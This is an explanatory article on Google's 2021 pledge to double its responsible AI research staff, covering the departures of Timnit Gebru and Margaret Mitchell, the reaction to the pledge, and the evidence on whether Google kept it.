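# Google's 2021 pledge to double its responsible AI research staff

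## What did Google promise in May 2021, and what led to it?

On 11 May 2021 Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering at Google, said that the responsible AI team she led would double to 200 researchers. She also said that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had committed to a larger operating budget for checking the company's code and products for harm. The Wall Street Journal reported both promises that day, and Kanebridge News reprinted the report under licence as *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*.

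"Responsible AI" is Google's name for research and engineering meant to find and reduce the harms AI can do, such as those from systems that work worse for one group of people than for another. Croak had held the post for less than three months. Google appointed her during a public dispute over how the company treats employees who criticise its technology. The dispute began with Timnit Gebru's departure in December 2020 and intensified in February 2021, when Google fired Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell had jointly led the Ethical AI team, a small research group that became part of Croak's organisation.

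### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 to work on bias in machine learning. The team began a year later, when two colleagues asked her to manage them, according to Bloomberg's spring 2021 investigation, *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She was already well known for a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT showing that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photo was nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women.

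The group stayed small. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, put it at about a dozen people, including sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. It mainly did research, and had to persuade product teams to act on its findings. When the team noticed that Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers, tended to assume an engineer was a "he", one member spoke quietly to an engineer on the project, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents that describe when an algorithm works well or badly, and Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also helped persuade Google to sell only a face-recognition service that identified public figures for vetted media customers. Microsoft and Amazon had for years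 sold services with far fewer limits.

Other groups at Google worked on similar safeguards, but Simonite describes them as more closely tied to the company's business priorities. The Ethical AI team's research covered a wider range of topics, which caused friction well before the dispute that ended Gebru's time at Google. In spring 2020, she wanted to use data from Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, to study whether a pedestrian's skin tone affected how well the technology worked. Bloomberg reported that the group spent months in discussions with Waymo and lawyers before it could proceed. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be reliable.

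### The paper on large language models

A language model is a program trained on text to predict a piece of text, such as the next word, from the words around it. Large language models are trained on a lot of text and have many parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and its Switch-C had about 1.6 trillion in 2021. Google's search engine used BERT to interpret long queries, so criticism of such models concerned technology used in the company's main business.

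Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Gebru, Mitchell and other colleagues. They asked whether these models had become too big, and based their argument on earlier findings rather than new experiments. They cited a published estimate that a single training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also pointed out that the people most exposed to climate change are the least likely to benefit from the models.

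The longest part of the paper is about training data. Text from the web is a skewed sample of what people think, because some groups write much more of it than others. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. Very large collections are also too big to document after the fact, which makes it hard to trace or repair a model's biases. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers.

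"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that language models learn the form of language without access to its meaning. High scores on tests of understanding could therefore mislead the field about its progress and draw effort away from other approaches. Readers are also easily misled, because people look for a speaker's intention behind any fluent text. The parrot in the title is a system that strings together likely words without reference to what they mean. Such a system may repeat abuse from its training data or produce extremist material for anyone who asks.

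Mitchell expected the paper to seem boring, and an academic who read the submitted version told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

### Two exits

In October 2020 Gebru told Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, about the draft, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. The next month Megan Kacholia, a vice president in the research division, called her into a video meeting and told her to either withdraw the paper, which was already under review at a conference, or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru had about a week to comply. Her manager, Samy Bengio, received a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to her but not send it.

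Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more open process for later work. Otherwise she would leave once her team was stable. The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the AI lab that housed her team. She accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because the documents made no difference. On 2 December, Kacholia replied that Google could not agree to the conditions and was ending Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the mailing-list email as conduct unfit for a manager.

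Gebru says Google fired her and Google says she resigned, but their accounts of what happened differ less than that suggests. In a message to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full, Dean said Gebru had written that she would leave and "work on an end date" if the company refused her demands. Gebru says she asked to negotiate a last day after her holiday. So she had raised the prospect of leaving, and Google picked the date without her. They dispute whether that counts as a resignation.

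Dean and Gebru disagree more about the paper. Dean wrote that reviewers got one day's notice instead of the two weeks Google requires, and that the draft left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in the draft, including some to work on shrinking models and measuring their bias. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

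Missing citations are a weak explanation for an order to withdraw the paper, though Dean may have had a point about them. Authors usually address such complaints by revising, and the conference accepted the paper. Simonite could not establish who gave the order or why. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

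After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her corporate email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google's security software flagged the activity in January, and the company locked her out. It fired her on 19 February. In a statement carried by Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration" (moving outside the company) of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Google said the decision followed recommendations from investigators and a review committee, The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reported.

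A person familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a more modest description of the files, saying Mitchell had been sending her old emails with Gebru about their experiences of discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Kahn (2021) wrote in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that the Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had already voiced concern about retaliation when Google first suspended her access. Both descriptions of the files could be true, since emails about discrimination at work may well contain other employees' private data.

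### Croak's appointment

Google announced on 18 February, the day before it fired Mitchell, that Croak would lead a new Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise inside Google Research. The centre's staff already worked at Google. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Croak took over the Ethical AI team, other fairness researchers in fields such as computer vision and language processing, and the engineers who build fairness products. Google said that spring that 10 teams had been merged, but its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) gives the number as "dozens". Croak reported to Dean, and Kacholia no longer oversaw these researchers.

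Some of the people the change was meant to calm objected to it. One member of the Ethical AI team complained of being among "the last to know", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*. Taipei Times quoted a tweet in which Gebru said Google was trying to "neutralize one Black woman with another". Croak, who is Black, had moderated a tense meeting between Dean, Kacholia and staff a few days after Gebru's exit. She also sat on an internal panel that reviews sensitive technology, and had asked for a copy of the disputed paper when Gebru mentioned the draft to her in 2020.

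Croak was known for her work on telephone networks. She holds more than 200 patents, many in voice over IP, which sends phone calls as data over the internet. She joined Google from the telecoms company AT&T in 2014 and worked on site reliability, the engineering that keeps large online services running, for businesses including advertising and YouTube. Her doctorate was in social psychology and quantitative analysis, with a dissertation on how social factors influence bias between groups.

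In *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Moghadam, 2021), an interview on the company's blog, Croak said she wanted researchers and engineers to produce frameworks, software and best practices that would let Google say its systems behaved responsibly. She promised to support both pure and applied research. She said people in the field could not yet agree on whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and she hoped they would argue about it "in a more diplomatic way". Her model was internet telephony, where teams with very different habits had fought hard before they learned to work together.

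In one of his February memos, Dean gave Google's lawyers a permanent role in sensitive research projects, Bloomberg reported. A Google source told Simonite that future work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from legal experts and product teams. Anyone Google hired under the later pledge would therefore work under closer supervision than Gebru had before the dispute. Bengio, whom the Ethical AI team regarded as an ally, resigned in April, when the team still had no permanent leads.

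### The pledge and its gaps

Croak announced the expansion at the Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything Festival, where the columnist Joanna Stern interviewed her. The Journal released the interview as a podcast, *Google's Marian Croak on Making AI Fair and Transparent* (2021). The day before the announcement, groups that promote diversity in AI had cut ties with Google. Croak called the departures of Gebru and Mitchell a tragedy and said she had taken the job because she thought she could bring some stability.

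According to the newspaper's article, as Kanebridge News reprinted it, Google planned to hire enough people to double Croak's team to 200 researchers "in the coming years". That phrase is the reporter's, not a quotation from Croak. The article also says Pichai had committed to a bigger operating budget for a team that evaluates code and products to prevent harm and discrimination.

Croak defended the spending by saying that acting responsibly was "fundamental to the good of the business" and that a company that failed to do so would severely damage its brand. She gave an example from health, one of the areas she wanted the group to concentrate on. Google had developed an algorithm that detects abnormal heart rhythms when a user places a fingertip on an Android phone. During development, the ethics team helped find that readings from people with darker skin varied more and contained more errors,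 which Google had to address before release.

The heart-rhythm work is a good example of what such a team can do for a product. It found a fault that engineers could fix before launch. A company can welcome that kind of finding much more easily than the question raised in Gebru's paper, which was whether Google and its rivals should be building ever larger models at all. Croak had also promised to support pure research, but the pledge did not specify how many of the 200 would do it.

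The pledge also had no deadline. Three days after the announcement, Tech Brew asked Google about money, and Google replied, "We don't have more details to share on funding" (*What on earth are they doing?*, 2021). Google did not publish a starting headcount either. A doubling to 200 implies about 100 researchers in May 2021, but that same spring a Google spokesman told Bloomberg that "hundreds of people" were working on responsible AI. Both can be right only if the pledge counted a narrower group, which Google did not define. Croak's organisation included engineers as well as researchers. The article also leaves open whether the team with the bigger budget was the one that would double.

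The Journal gave the goal as 200 people. Cho's *Let's Not Become Evil"... Google Doubles AI Ethics Research Staff* cited the Journal but gave 400, probably because Cho took 200 as the team's existing size and doubled it.

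## How was the pledge received?

Several organisations in AI ethics had stopped taking Google's money before Croak announced the expansion. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for research on the harms of algorithms, suspended Google as a sponsor a little over a week after the company fired Mitchell, as VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reported. FAccT was close to the dispute, since Gebru had co-founded it, Mitchell was one of its programme chairs, and it had just accepted "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots".

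Michael Ekstrand, a computer scientist at Boise State University, shared the job of finding sponsors for the FAccT conference with a Google employee. He told VentureBeat that the executive committee thought Google's sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community". The top package that year cost $75,000 and included a large logo on the website, thanks from the stage and eight free registrations, according to FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*. In the statement, the organisers also worried that the conference might give its sponsors legitimacy. Google was trying to win back researchers' trust, and the association with FAccT would have helped.

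The suspension was mild. Ekstrand called it a "pause" in Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*, and said Google could apply the next year on the same terms as anyone else. DeepMind, the AI lab Google bought in 2014, remained a sponsor. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) recorded in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* that the conference's steering committee voted to reject Google and Meta in 2022, but that FAccT accepted $75,000 from DeepMind. They warned that such votes might exclude only companies with a recent public scandal, even when those companies had much in common with other sponsors.

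On 10 May 2021, the day before the pledge, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) announced in a joint statement that they were ending their sponsorship from Google. None of the three had turned down a corporate sponsor before. All three work to make AI research more diverse (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language), and Gebru had founded Black in AI. They objected to the firing of Gebru, Mitchell and April Christina Curley, a recruiter who says Google dismissed her for calling out racism. The sums involved were modest. The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021) cited Wired's figures of $20,000 for Queer in AI and $15,000 for Widening NLP over the past year.

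The groups wrote their statement before Croak spoke, so they were not responding to her plan. They asked Google to allow research critical of its products, to adopt the changes demanded by the employee protest group Google Walkout, and to hire and support more diverse researchers, but they did not ask for a bigger ethics team. They also offered to meet Google's leaders.

### The team Google had just gutted

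Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and helped organise the 2018 staff walkout at Google, told Tech Brew that the pledge was a desperate move. She said Google had just "very publicly decimated" the group it was promising to double.

Whittaker's charge, taken literally, conflates two groups. Google had removed the leaders of the Ethical AI team, which had about ten members, but it promised to double Croak's organisation. VentureBeat counted about 100 engineers from 10 teams in that organisation in March, which is consistent with a doubling to 200. Google could therefore have kept its promise without adding anyone to the Ethical AI team. This hardly helps Google's case, because Whittaker was complaining about what had happened to the people who did the critical work.

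Tech Brew asked Google whether it was putting appearances ahead of changes to its business. A representative pointed to an earlier statement that the company had "pulled together 10 teams" under Croak to strengthen and expand the work. Putting those teams under one vice president added no researchers, and the team that had lost its leaders still had no new ones, though the change may well have made the teams easier to coordinate.

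Ghaffary (2021) described that team's situation in *Google claims commitment to ethical AI*, published by the news site Recode in June. Members said they had been in limbo for months. They took turns running the weekly staff meeting and sought advice from their former bosses, who no longer worked at Google. Two researchers had volunteered to take on a key part of Mitchell's job, keeping other Google teams informed about the group's work. Some newer members didn't know whom to ask about their salary or how to get into the company's research tools. Several people were thinking of leaving.

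Most of Ghaffary's sources inside the team were anonymous, and they had reasons to be angry. But their accounts were specific, and Google, which declined to comment on the team, did not dispute them. Even as it promised to hire about 100 people, Google had not replaced the two who had led its best-known ethics group.

Jeff Dean told research staff in February that Google would regain trust by continuing to publish cutting-edge work. In May he said that the affair had been a "reputational hit" and that it was time to move on. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, had turned down a $60,000 Google research grant in protest. He told Ghaffary that the company's reputation among academics was "basically irreparable", at least in the medium term. Google funds many other academics, so Dean may have judged the wider mood better than Stark did. Good papers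 could repair Google's reputation, but they would do little for researchers who had no manager and did not know which of their findings the company would let them publish.

### Would more researchers help?

Whittaker also predicted, in the same Tech Brew article, that Google would fill the new posts with people who wouldn't raise issues that threatened its profits. Nobody could check this in May 2021 because the hiring had barely begun. The prediction could come true even if Google didn't intend it. Tech Brew reported that some candidates were already turning down interviews, and the people most troubled by the firings were probably the most likely to refuse.

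Dylan Baker, a software engineer who worked on ethical AI at Google, told Tech Brew that adding staff was "nothing but posturing" because executives valued "control and loyalty" and would block or fire anyone they found threatening. The New Republic similarly argued that a company whose investigators interrogate employees and search their email is a poor place for research that may criticise it.

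Baker's argument holds up better than Whittaker's prediction because it doesn't depend on whom Google hires. Even a brave recruit who had watched two team leaders lose their jobs would have to think about the consequences of a critical paper. Some members of the Ethical AI team told Ghaffary they feared this.

Calling the pledge "nothing but posturing" goes too far. In the same month, Google announced an AI dermatology app, and critics pointed out that its test data contained far too few images of darker skin. Ghaffary suggested that the Ethical AI team might have helped prevent this if Google had consulted it. The fault resembles the one Croak said her staff had helped find in the heart-rhythm algorithm. More staff checking for such faults could make products better for users, even if those staff could not publish criticism of the company. But Baker is right about research that questions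 the products themselves, which Gebru and Mitchell had done before they lost their jobs.

Google wrote in its 2021 progress update that it had made research review more consistent and transparent, assigned human resources specialists to certain sensitive departures, and more than doubled its staff retention team. Dean had promised researchers clearer guidance on each step of the review and on who was accountable for it. But he left Baker's objection unanswered, because he did not address whether the ethics team could critically examine technology in Google's own commercial products, an omission Bloomberg (2021) pointed out.

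### Croak and the staff she inherited

One member of the Ethical AI team wrote on Twitter that she had not known about the plan to double the staff, according to Tech Brew. Large companies often announce hiring plans without telling every employee first, but this team had also received no advance notice of an announcement in February.

Before Croak's appointment, Alex Hanna and other members of the team drafted a letter asking for changes to the research organisation's structure. Croak held informal talks with them. One researcher told Ghaffary that Croak had invited the team to help write a charter, "disappeared for a month or two" and came back with the new organisation already in place. The team learned of the reorganisation from Bloomberg. So did Mitchell, who was still suspended and wrote that she seemed to have been "completely erased", as The Next Web's *Google’s restructuring of its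 AI teams sparks further criticism* reported. Croak told the team there had been a miscommunication about the announcement. That is believable, but after such a bad start she had good reason to tell the team about the May announcement beforehand.

Responding to Croak's appointment, Gebru said in VentureBeat's *Google's new AI ethics lead calls for more diplomatic conversation* that she had admired Croak and confided in her, and found it "incredibly hurtful" to see her "legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done. VentureBeat also noted that Google's announcement mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell, and that Croak discussed self-driving cars and medical diagnosis but not large language models.

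Ghaffary's sources had more practical doubts. They thought Croak was too senior to run the team day to day and had little experience in AI ethics, though her doctorate had dealt with bias between groups. Some believed she meant well but lacked the power to change how Google treated critical research. This was a reasonable worry, since she reported to Dean, whose decisions had helped start the dispute. Tech Brew also mentioned criticism of her earlier patents on surveillance technology, but named neither the patents nor the critics, so it is hard to give the complaint much weight.

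Croak presented herself as someone who could steady the group. She told staff in February that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate, Silicon Republic reported. In May she said she had hoped to "carry on the work and have a larger impact", in the Journal article that Kanebridge News reprinted. A calm, well-connected executive may have been useful to the ten teams as a whole, but by June Croak had not given the Ethical AI team the manager it needed.

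Some people at Google disapproved of the firings but still wanted to stay. An employee in the wider research division, who strongly disapproved of how Google had treated Gebru, told Ghaffary it would feel "irresponsible for no one who cares about ethics to be here". That is probably the best argument for joining Croak's organisation in 2021.

### Was it ethics-washing?

In the coverage by the Journal, Tech Brew and Ghaffary, nobody outside Google welcomed the pledge. This is weak evidence that nobody approved, because Tech Brew and Ghaffary mostly interviewed people already involved in the dispute. Android Central's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai touts the importance of AI ethics* came closest to a friendly account, presenting the plan as support for projects such as LaMDA, Google's language model for conversation.

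The closest thing to an outside defence dates from 2019 and concerns a different project, an ethics council that Google set up and soon dissolved. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, who had agreed to join the council, rejected the idea that it was only for show. "I just don't think Google is that stupid," she said in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. She added that companies like Google worry about liability and want to show that they have tried to act well.

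Whittaker thought the 2021 expansion was for show, saying Google wanted "to look ethical without actually changing their business practices". This is usually called ethics-washing, in which a company adopts the language and job titles of ethics to gain credibility or prevent regulation, but carries on as before.

A department that serves as ethics-washing can still do honest work. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) draws a comparison with tobacco companies, which funded scientists whose interests did not threaten them, such as those studying heredity and cancer. Industry lawyers then cited the results as independent evidence that the causes of lung disease were uncertain. The individual studies could be sound, but harm came from the lack of money to study other questions. By the same reasoning, 200 Google researchers could write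 excellent papers on measuring bias while none of them asked whether the company should build ever larger models. Anyone testing for ethics-washing would therefore have to look for topics the researchers had not studied, as well as for bad papers.

Motive is a poor test of the pledge, because a company that fixes a faulty product to protect its brand has still fixed it. Croak had defended the spending partly as protection for Google's brand, which a cynic could take as an admission of self-interest.

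The cost of the expansion doesn't settle whether Google was sincere, because the company could afford it either way. Google spent more than $27 billion on research and development in 2020. Even if each of 100 new researchers cost $1 million a year, the total would be $100 million, less than half of one per cent of that sum.

Better evidence would come from decisions in which Google gave up something it wanted. Its researchers might publish unwelcome findings about its main products and keep their jobs. A product team might delay or cancel a profitable launch because of a problem the researchers found; the heart-rhythm work is a modest example. Google could also publicly commit to academic freedom and explain who can stop a paper and on what grounds. The Ethical AI team had asked for both, and Ghaffary reported in June that Google had acted on neither.

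Google had an early chance to address the criticism a week after the pledge, at its annual developer conference. Pichai presented plans for products built on language models, and The Verge noted that the company did not respond to its own research into the dangers of these models. Companies are unlikely to criticize themselves at a product launch, so this counts only a little against Google.

Headcount is easier to check than any of this but would be weaker evidence. Critics were unconvinced even about headcount a year later. Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Hanna, who had by then left Google, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened".

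## Was the pledge kept?

Google had probably not doubled Croak's organisation within nine months of the pledge. In its 2021 progress update, Google described the organisation as "growing to 200 experts", so it was still short of the target late that year. Hanna, who left in February 2022, said the doubling hadn't happened. Google is not known to have published a headcount since, so nobody outside the company can say whether it met the target later.

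The 2021 update also used the word "experts", whereas Croak had promised 200 researchers. "Experts" could include the engineers and product staff who worked alongside the researchers, which would make the target easier to reach.

### What the witnesses could see

Most of the evidence comes from June 2022, when Emerging Tech Brew asked Google about its progress. Google declined to give a timeline or say how staffing and funding had changed over the year. Croak said in a statement that the company was "continuing to grow our teams working on Responsible AI" and spending more on the work overall.

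Croak ran the organisation and must have known its size, so she was the best-placed witness. But her statement would be true whether she had added five people or ninety. A good number would have been welcome publicity that summer, and Google had already published the target. Large companies often keep team sizes private, though, so Google's silence is only weak evidence that the number was bad.

Hanna, a former senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team, told Emerging Tech Brew that the team had been sceptical of the promise from the start, and that it seemed to her more "marketing-oriented than actual reality". She would probably have noticed if the organisation around her had doubled, but her own team was only about a tenth of it, and she may not have known how many posts were open or how many offers Google had made. She was also hardly neutral, having gone to work for the Distributed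 AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Still, Google could have refuted her with a single figure and chose not to.

The timing of Hanna's departure limits her evidence more than any bias does. She and Dylan Baker, the engineer who had called the pledge posturing, left Google in February 2022. (One encyclopedia article wrongly says 2023, but both were already speaking as former employees in June 2022.) Since the pledge had no deadline, Hanna could say that Google hadn't doubled the team in the nine months before she left, but not that it had broken the pledge.

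Two people who still worked at Google were more positive. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Croak's organisation, praised its new structure. Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer there whom Google had just put on paid leave, thought the company was "heading in the right direction". Emerging Tech Brew quotes neither of them on headcount.

### Whom to count

Even someone with Google's full staff list would have to decide who counted as responsible AI research staff. Google had given the number of merged teams as both 10 and "dozens", and Doshi later said five or six. The counts may cover different levels of the organisation, with small groups inside larger ones, but Google hasn't explained the difference.

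The teams in the organisation also changed. The original 10 included people working on technology for disabled users, according to BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters report. By June 2022 the accessibility team had moved to what Doshi called Google's "core" business. If Croak's starting figure of about 100 included that team, she had to replace those people before the organisation could grow.

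Other people did similar work outside her organisation. Doshi mentioned researchers who studied fairness in particular fields, such as image recognition, as well as product, legal and policy teams. Google also had a Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI Principles, the rules it adopted in 2018 for what it would and wouldn't build. That team had about 30 people in January 2024, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024).

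An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose Croak's organisation starts with 100 people, and 80 others do similar work elsewhere at Google. Over two years she hires 60 people from outside, and 20 of her staff leave the company. An accessibility team of 10 moves to another division. Google then transfers 70 of the 80 others into her organisation, where they continue the same work.

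| Test | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people in Croak's organisation | 100 + 60 − 20 − 10 + 70 = 200 | Pass |
| 100 net new hires | 60 − 20 = 40 | Fail |
| 200 people across the company | 180 + 60 − 20 = 220 | Pass |

Without the transfer, Croak's organisation would have 130 people and fail the first test, even though Google would employ the same people to do the same work.

The pledge, as Kanebridge News reprinted it, is closest to a combination of the first two tests, because the extra researchers were to be new hires. Moving existing employees under Croak would therefore not count, even if the organisation chart then showed a team of the promised size.

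The company-wide test is almost useless because Google would have passed it before Croak made the pledge, going by the "hundreds of people" its spokesman had mentioned to Bloomberg. In a 2022 blog post, *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, Google said that "more than 200 Googlers across the company" worked full time on putting responsible practices into operation. That number matches the target but doesn't prove that Google kept its pledge, because it covers the whole company and may leave out researchers who don't do that work.

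Including part-time helpers could inflate a count further. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), the number of employees who volunteered to advise colleagues on the principles and test products for unfairness rose from 75 to 423 in about a year. They volunteered through a scheme that lets staff spend a fifth of their time on a side project. If all 423 used their full allowance, they would do the work of about 85 full-time employees.

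### After 2022

Croak still led the organisation on 24 January 2023, when she reviewed its year in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023). That month, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, laid off about 12,000 people. The responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

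Three people would be 3% of a team of 100 and 1.5% of a team of 200. More people may have been laid off, but on this evidence the layoffs didn't undo any doubling that had taken place. Losing the head of governance probably mattered more than one would expect from the number of layoffs alone.

Google's later reports on responsible AI describe its teams' work but don't give the number of staff. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) counts more than 150 exercises by its Content Adversarial Red Team, which tries to provoke AI products into producing harmful material so that Google can fix the weaknesses. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) counts more than 350 for 2025 alone. Neither report includes a budget for the responsibility teams.

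The rise in red-team exercises suggests that Google tested more, but it is weak evidence that staffing grew, because the company also said that AI tools help its testers try more attacks. This kind of red-teaming is also only part of the work that Croak's organisation was set up to do.

Google's inconsistent figures make it hard to use publication counts as a proxy for the team's growth. They ought to be a better proxy, since much of Croak's organisation did research and a team that doubles should eventually publish more. In late 2021, Google claimed more than 500 papers on "responsible innovation" since 2018. In *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), it claimed more than 300 on "Responsible AI" since 2012. The total for a longer period can't be lower, so Google must have changed what it counted.

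Even a consistent series of paper counts would be weak evidence of Croak's hiring, because the totals cover the whole company and, by 2024, include papers from Google DeepMind. Papers also take months or years to appear, and researchers who spend their time helping product teams fix faults may publish far fewer than others.

### The money and the paper reviews

Pichai's budget promise is even harder to check than the headcount, because Google published neither the old budget nor the new one. Croak's statement about increasing investment in 2022 is the closest Google came to reporting progress. The one large sum in the 2025 report, $120 million, was for AI education and training around the world.

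Google's promise to change how it reviewed research papers was more specific. In 2020 it had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, which asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a reprint of another Reuters report.

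One of the three papers showed how to extract training data from large language models. Its co-author Nicholas Carlini told colleagues in February 2021 that company lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and required the authors to delete the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content. Google said it had no objection to the topic and had corrected legal terms that the authors used inaccurately. That could explain an edit to a word like "breach", but it's hard to see how "concerns" is legally inaccurate.

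At a staff meeting that month, Jeff Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing", BusinessLive reported. He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, promised that by the end of June scientists would have a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and guide them through the process. She said most papers would need no extra vetting.

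By the end of 2021 Google was calling its review process for papers more consistent and transparent. Hanna, however, told Emerging Tech Brew that although Croak encouraged the team to continue its research, getting approval to publish was "really arduous", and the outcome was "arbitrary" because so much depended on which reviewer a paper got. She said the problem "never really got resolved".

Hanna is a more reliable source on the review process than on headcount, because she had to take her own work through it. Google may well have introduced the questionnaire and still left reviewers with too much discretion, in which case both accounts are partly true. Google declined to tell Emerging Tech Brew whether it had made any changes to the process, even though it had announced months earlier that it had.

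El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a Google research scientist, co-authored a paper in late 2022 arguing that AI models cannot be large, robust and private all at once. He told Bloomberg that Google questioned his working on the paper under its name. He dropped the affiliation and published as an academic, then left the company in February 2023. This is only his account, but the situation he describes resembles the choice Google had earlier given Gebru.

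### Could the larger team change products?

Doshi defended the reorganisation for reasons unrelated to its size, saying that bringing the teams under one set of leaders had made them more visible within Google and let them agree on common goals. Her example was the Ethical AI team's model cards. The combined organisation was building tools to produce them more automatically, so that product teams had less to write by hand. This is an advantage of combining the teams, since ten separate groups might have struggled to build such tools.

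Lemoine said that Croak's organisation sat within Google Research and that the teams behind Search, Ads and YouTube didn't need its approval to launch anything. He and his colleagues had to persuade each team that an ethics review would improve its product. If a team wasn't persuaded, he said, "it's not like they stop making the product". YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews, perhaps because users complained to them when something went wrong, but Lemoine considered them exceptions.

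Baker thought that product teams had little incentive to change anything for ethical reasons and that Google was pushing the researchers to stick to research. He said no amount of money for the team would alter the balance of power, since executives could still "fire everybody tomorrow".

Google's cloud division required reviews of its AI products and of custom projects for customers, and a custom project could go ahead only if all four executives on a committee agreed. Before Croak's pledge, and without her organisation, the division turned down many proposals to assess people's creditworthiness and then paused such work altogether, because the systems might disadvantage women or minorities. These decisions lost Google business. Croak's team was much larger but only advisory, so it had no power to block such projects.

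In 2022 Google also held back Imagen, a system that turns text into pictures, partly because it tended to show people with lighter skin and to match jobs to gender stereotypes. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December and rushed to put similar technology into the company's products.

The Bloomberg investigation of April 2023 drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. They said the ethics group that Google had promised to strengthen was "disempowered and demoralized", and that staff responsible for the safety of new products had been told not to get in the way. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary outside the cloud division. Most of the sources were anonymous, but they were far more numerous than in 2022, and the claim about voluntary reviews matches Lemoine's account.

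Google did review its chatbot, Bard, before launching it. The company had decided in 2021 that no large language model should launch without a full check against its AI Principles. Members of the Responsible Innovation team concluded that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm, and they advised against the launch. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled the reviewers in March 2023. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards.

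Gennai had prepared her team for such compromises in December. Google scored products on their readiness for launch. She told the team that child safety still had to reach 100%, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Bias was one of the main problems Croak's researchers were there to study.

Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. A Google spokesperson said the company was "continuing to invest" in the teams that apply its AI Principles, and again gave no figures.

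## Where did the responsible AI teams go?

Google reorganised its responsibility teams repeatedly after 2021. The moves are easy to mix up because at least three groups had similar names. Croak's organisation mainly did research and built tools. The Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects against Google's AI Principles. The AI responsibility team at Google DeepMind tested the lab's Gemini models for dangers such as helping users make weapons.

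| Date | Group | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Joins Google's compliance office |
| April 2023 | Croak's organisation | Stays in Google Research, under a new head |
| January 2024 | Responsible Innovation | Loses its leader; 90% of staff go to Trust and Safety |
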